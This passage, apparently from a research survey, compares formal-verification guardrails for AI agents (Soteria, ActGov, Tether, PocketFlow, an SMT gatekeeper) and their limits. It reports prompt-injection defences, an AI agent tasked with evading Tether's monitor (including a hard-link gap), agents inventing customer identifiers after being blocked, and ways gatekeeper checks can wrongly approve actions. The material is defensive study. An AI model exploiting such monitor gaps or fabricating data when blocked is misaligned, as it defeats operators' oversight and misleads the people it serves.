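On average across all models and benchmarks, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. It never broke a rule, but this is to be expected, because the monitor blocks any call that would break one and the researchers counted violations of the same rules. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

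The higher success rate is more surprising, since guardrails usually make agents less useful. Some of the gain comes from just having a plan. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with an unverified plan completed 44% of tasks without a violation and broke rules 13 times. Verifying the plan raised success to 46% and reduced the violations to 10. Adding a library of ready-made, verified sub-plans for standard procedures raised success to 50%, and adding the monitor raised it to 60% and eliminated the violations. So the monitor prevents most of the violations, while the plan mainly helps the agent finish the task.

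Soteria makes the agent somewhat less useful on longer tasks. Opus completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks without a guardrail and only 18.6% with Soteria, although more than half of its unguarded completions broke a rule. Soteria costs more on the airline and retail tasks because they require a new plan each time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there Soteria was cheaper because the agent wasted fewer steps.

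These results look much better than those of the earlier study, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents rarely finished their tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues report that those agents failed mainly by inventing customer identifiers after the monitor blocked their first attempt. Soteria can limit this with rules about where data comes from, such as requiring a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation. A blocked agent can also look for another route in the plan. These features are only a plausible explanation for the better results, because the studies also used different tasks and models.

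Agent-C, another system in the survey, uses an SMT solver while the language model is writing a tool call, so that the model produces a call that follows the rules and nothing has to be blocked. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Offering an agent a permitted alternative seems to work better than just refusing.

### Proofs made before deployment

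A verifier can also check the rules themselves before the agent starts work. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect agents against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. It reduces the circumstances of each tool call to a fixed list of facts, each with a limited number of possible values. These facts include whether the task permits the tool and whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted page.

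A language model proposes the rules. An SMT solver then searches for a combination of facts r and a verdict v (allow or deny) that satisfies

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v).

The solver looks for a possible situation in which the rules give a verdict that a security requirement forbids. If it finds one, the model has to revise the rules. ActGov deploys the rules only after the solver has returned "unsat" for every requirement. At run time, an ordinary program applies the finished rules, so the solver adds no delay.

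A language model provides some of the facts to which ActGov applies its rules, including where an argument came from. If the model mistakes an attacker's address for one the user supplied, ActGov applies correct rules to a false fact.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, none of the test attacks succeeded against ActGov with any of four models, whereas 3% to 7% succeeded without a defence. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. The AgentDyn benchmark is harder because its legitimate tasks also require the agent to follow information from outside. At most 0.7% of its attacks succeeded against ActGov, compared with 4% to 11% without a defence, and task completion fell by up to 17 points.

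ActGov worked far less well on unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, an agent completed only 10% of the ordinary AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60% with rules developed on AgentDyn and 77% with no defence. No attack succeeded, but that was mostly because ActGov refused nearly everything.

The policy prover in OpenShell also checks rules before the agent runs. According to NVIDIA, it uses formal logic to determine whether an agent's permissions stay within limits set by the operator, including any access that connected services add. For example, if a company lets an agent read a code repository but not change it, and a connected service adds permission to write, the prover can find this combination. The proof covers only the permissions in the prover's model, and the separate supervisor still has to enforce them on each request.

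Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verified part of the software that carries out an agent's actions. They chose PocketFlow, a small framework for connecting language models to tools. In their Dafny model, the AI is a procedure with no code inside, so the verifier has to assume it could return any action of the right type. The proof shows that whatever the AI proposes, PocketFlow will

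- read files only inside the agent's workspace,
- call only tools on an approved list, and
- stop after a fixed number of steps.

The proof therefore holds for any AI, including a much more capable one. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the framework, and it has to do so only once. Claude wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

The guarantee is strong only if the list of actions is narrow. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. If one of the approved tools is a command line, the agent can do almost anything through it without breaking a rule. The guarantee also requires that the agent have no other way to affect the outside world.

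Moon and Varshney found a subtler problem when they applied their method to an agent that retrieves documents. Their rule template had no field for some of this agent's actions. A version of the model with access to the agent's code left the nearest field empty, so the rule that every entry in that field must be permitted was trivially true, like the refund rule that checked for "paid" when the software wrote "PAID". The specification still passed all three quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

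### Running a command before allowing it

Command lines are hard to check in advance because one short command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the command first, on a disposable copy of the file system, and holds back its network requests. It records what the command asks the operating system to do, translates this into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a policy written in Lean. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

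Every file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive. Suppose a company lets its agent upload a status report but wants to keep its inventory private.

| Command | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Block |

The first and third commands are identical, so a gatekeeper that checked each command separately would have to treat them alike. Tether can distinguish them because the label moves with the data. The result would be the same even if the agent copied the inventory through ten temporary files.

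Tether can't observe what a script does with data internally, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. A world model needs this kind of over-approximation.

Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that the 24-rule policy has seven properties. One is that data marked Secret can reach only local hosts, and another is that the agent can't modify protected system files apart from listed exceptions. The proofs work by induction and cover runs of any length.

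They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents do ordinary work, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks that it could fully model, along with 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of those harmless runs, the agent had tried to edit a protected file that the task didn't mention, which a company might want to stop anyway. They also tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command. It caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave Auto Mode Tether's rules, it blocked only 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it also caught fewer of the attacks (89.2%).

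Tether's perfect score is less general than it looks. The researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. They also left out many runs. By their count, 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second would require someone to judge the content, for example because the agent makes a harmful change to code it is allowed to edit. Another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. If these are shares of all replayable runs, the perfect score covers only about 36% of the first benchmark and 6% of the second.

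The Lean proofs also don't cover the translation from operating-system requests to abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent told to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. They could permanently fix each gap they found, but ten test tasks can't show that no gaps remain.

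### Is a satisfiable formula a proof?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, present a gatekeeper that uses an SMT solver differently from the others. It combines the current state s, the proposed action a and the safety rules Φ into the formula

s ∧ a ∧ Φ.

The gatekeeper carries out the action if the solver finds values that make the formula true, and blocks the action if the formula is contradictory. Wu and colleagues describe the values the solver finds as a proof that the action is consistent with the rules.

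In their main example, an agent may transfer at most 500 a day. Let o be the total so far and x the new transfer, so the new total is o′ = o + x, and the rule is o′ ≤ 500. If the agent has already sent 450 and proposes another 100, then o′ = 550 and the formula is contradictory. If it proposes 40, then o′ = 490 and the formula is satisfiable. The test is reliable here because o and x are both known, so the new total has only one possible value. If that value obeys the rule, no other outcome can break it.

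The test fails for the online shop's £90 refund, because the pending amount p is unknown. With £380 already recorded, the formula is

0 ≤ p ≤ 40 ∧ total = 470 + p ∧ total ≤ 500.

The solver can set p = 0 and return "sat", so this gatekeeper would approve the refund. But if all £40 goes through, the total will be £510. The formula tests only whether the refund could follow the rule, so a "sat" result doesn't rule out the violation the shop needs to prevent.

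Let F(x) be everything known about the state and the action, where x stands for all the values involved, including those nobody knows. Wu and colleagues' test is

∃x. F(x) ∧ Φ(x),

which means that some possible outcome obeys the rules. A proof of safety requires

¬∃x. F(x) ∧ ¬Φ(x),

which means that no possible outcome breaks them. The two tests agree if F leaves exactly one possible value for everything the rules mention. Wu and colleagues assume that each action has a single predictable result and that it does exactly what its formal version describes. Under those assumptions a satisfiable formula is enough, and their induction proof that every later state is safe depends on them. Most real actions have some uncertain result, if only because a connection may fail halfway.

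A programmer could also leave a value open by accident. A second rule in the transfer example allows the daily limit to differ from 500 only if the agent's privilege level is at least 10. The paper's equations for the two actions give the new total and the new limit but not the new privilege level. If someone programmed them literally, the solver could pick level 10 for the next state and approve any change to the limit. The paper's argument avoids this by using the current level. A gatekeeper that used the same equations to search for violations would refuse even legitimate changes, because the solver could pick a level below 10, but somebody would soon notice the refusals.

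Searching for violations fails when the records contradict each other. For example, if one record gives the limit as 500 and another as 600, no values satisfy F, so the solver finds no violation and the gatekeeper approves everything. To prevent this, the gatekeeper should first check that F by itself is satisfiable, and then that F together with a violation is unsatisfiable.

In Wu and colleagues' transfer tests, the gatekeeper gave the right verdict on every run with five language models. A language model acting as judge was right between 43% and 100% of the time, depending on the model proposing the actions. The researchers built the scenarios themselves and present them as illustrations, not a statistical test. They acknowledge that their method establishes only that an action violates none of the stated rules.

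### The systems side by side

| System | What it models | What the proof or check establishes | When it runs | What people have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soteria | Plans, tools and a log of calls | The plan follows the rules on every path | Before the run, and again before each call | The tool descriptions, the rules and the monitor |
| ActGov | A fixed list of facts about each call | The rules never give a forbidden verdict | Proof before deployment, rules applied before each call | The language model that extracts some of the facts |
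| Tether | Files, hosts, labels and 11 kinds of action | The policy has seven properties in runs of any length | Proof before deployment, policy applied after a trial run of each command | The operating system, the sandbox and the translation into actions |
| PocketFlow proof | Four kinds of action | The framework carries out only permitted actions | Proof before deployment, verified code runs at each step | Dafny, its compiler and the absence of any other route |
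| OpenShell prover | The permissions that a policy grants | Permissions stay within the operator's limits | Before the policy takes effect | The model of permissions and the supervisor |
| Wu and colleagues' gatekeeper | A few values, such as totals and privileges | Some outcome obeys the rules | Before each action | Complete knowledge of the state and the formal version of the action |

The proofs themselves take little time. Wu and colleagues' solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, while a language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds. The real difference is smaller because the 0.44 milliseconds covers only the solver. AgentProof, another system in the survey, checks diagrams of agent workflows with up to 5,000 steps in under a second. It found that 55% of 18 workflows failed a rule about human approval.

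The steps around the proof are slower. Tether's method of recording system requests slowed the experiments noticeably, and ActGov has to query a language model for some of its facts. Dantas and colleagues could find figures for the added runtime of only one of six enforcement systems, and none of the studies measured how much longer a whole task took.

People also have to prepare the rules. For each benchmark, He and colleagues spent a few hours, mostly reading the policy and checking the formulas that a language model had drafted. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. This is a modest amount of work for a company with one well-written policy, but it has to be repeated for every new domain.

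Most of these results come from the people who built the systems, and nobody seems to have repeated them independently. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest grade for certainty, usually because each rested on one or two studies in a narrow area. Most of the newer results would probably get a similar grade.

### What the rules cover

| Kind of rule | Example | System |
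| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | Read files only inside the workspace | PocketFlow proof |
| Order of steps | Check for flown flights before cancelling | Soteria |
| Required follow-up | Read a file back after writing it | Soteria |
| Flow of data | Never send secret data to an outside host | Tether |
| Spending | Transfer no more than 500 a day | Wu and colleagues' gatekeeper |

Soteria can't enforce the follow-up rule just by refusing actions, so it proves that every successful path through the plan includes the required step and checks for unfinished obligations at the end of the task. It still can't force the agent to continue. If the agent stops halfway, the file is left unchecked, and Soteria can only record the task as incomplete.

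None of these systems verifies that an agent is honest. He and colleagues checked their coverage of an airline's policy only for rules that concern changes to data and can be tested against a log of calls. An agent could therefore follow every formula and still wrongly tell a passenger that they aren't entitled to a refund. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because judging them requires interpreting the AI's words.

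The systems also don't track what happens after a call leaves the computer. Soteria can prove that the agent checked a reservation before cancelling it, but not that the passenger has another way home. Tether can keep an inventory private, but it can't determine whether a permitted change to a program will make somebody's brakes fail. A company can turn some of these dangers into rules about calls, for instance by requiring a person to approve any change to safety software. The proof then shows that somebody approved the change, but that person still has to judge whether it is harmful.

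### Closed domains and missing demonstrations

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has been one of the main critics of guaranteed safe AI, the framework proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues. He objected that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains and that its supporters had no demonstration of it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by supporters, names his talk "Formal Verification is Overrated" as one of the two most substantive critiques.

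Supporters agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. They replied that the framework was less than a year old and that, as far as they knew, none of its researchers had promised a major project for 2024. Several had chosen to work on concepts first and wait for AI to get better at writing code and formal proofs. They expected projects funded by ARIA and others to serve as tests.

They were right about AI writing proofs, which language models now do for Tether and PocketFlow. ARIA has since moved its focus to cybersecurity, so the clearest demonstrations with language-model agents have come from universities and companies. These systems provide the demonstration that was demanded, at least for tool calls. Soteria is the strongest example because it made agents more successful at their tasks while enforcing the rules.

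A comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* went further and called it "risible" to think that anyone could build useful sound over-approximations or verify non-trivial safety properties. Tether is a partial counterexample. It assumes that a script passes on everything it reads, which is cautious enough to catch indirect copying but led to few false alarms. The property that secret data never reaches an outside host, however long the run, is also non-trivial. But Tether's designers have only tested whether their translation captures everything a command does, so they haven't shown that the over-approximation is sound.

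The same commenter approved of monitoring a running system but considered it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. Soteria needs both a proof and a monitor, because the proof covers the plan and the agent may not follow it. The monitor has to check what the agent actually does.

The part of the objection about closed domains still holds, and the new results mostly support it. ActGov's rules nearly stopped an agent from working when the tasks changed. PocketFlow's proof covers four kinds of action, and Soteria needs a new set of formulas for each policy. He and colleagues used only the 43 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks that involve the terminal, files and documents.

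Another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked what share of economically valuable work people could formally verify. Tether's figures offer a first hint for software work, where somebody had to judge the content in roughly a quarter of the runs. That fraction is likely to be higher in jobs that are mostly writing to people. Dalrymple and colleagues also had much larger dangers in mind than a wrongly cancelled flight. To check actions for those dangers, a verifier would need a model of people, viruses or machines, which none of these systems contains.
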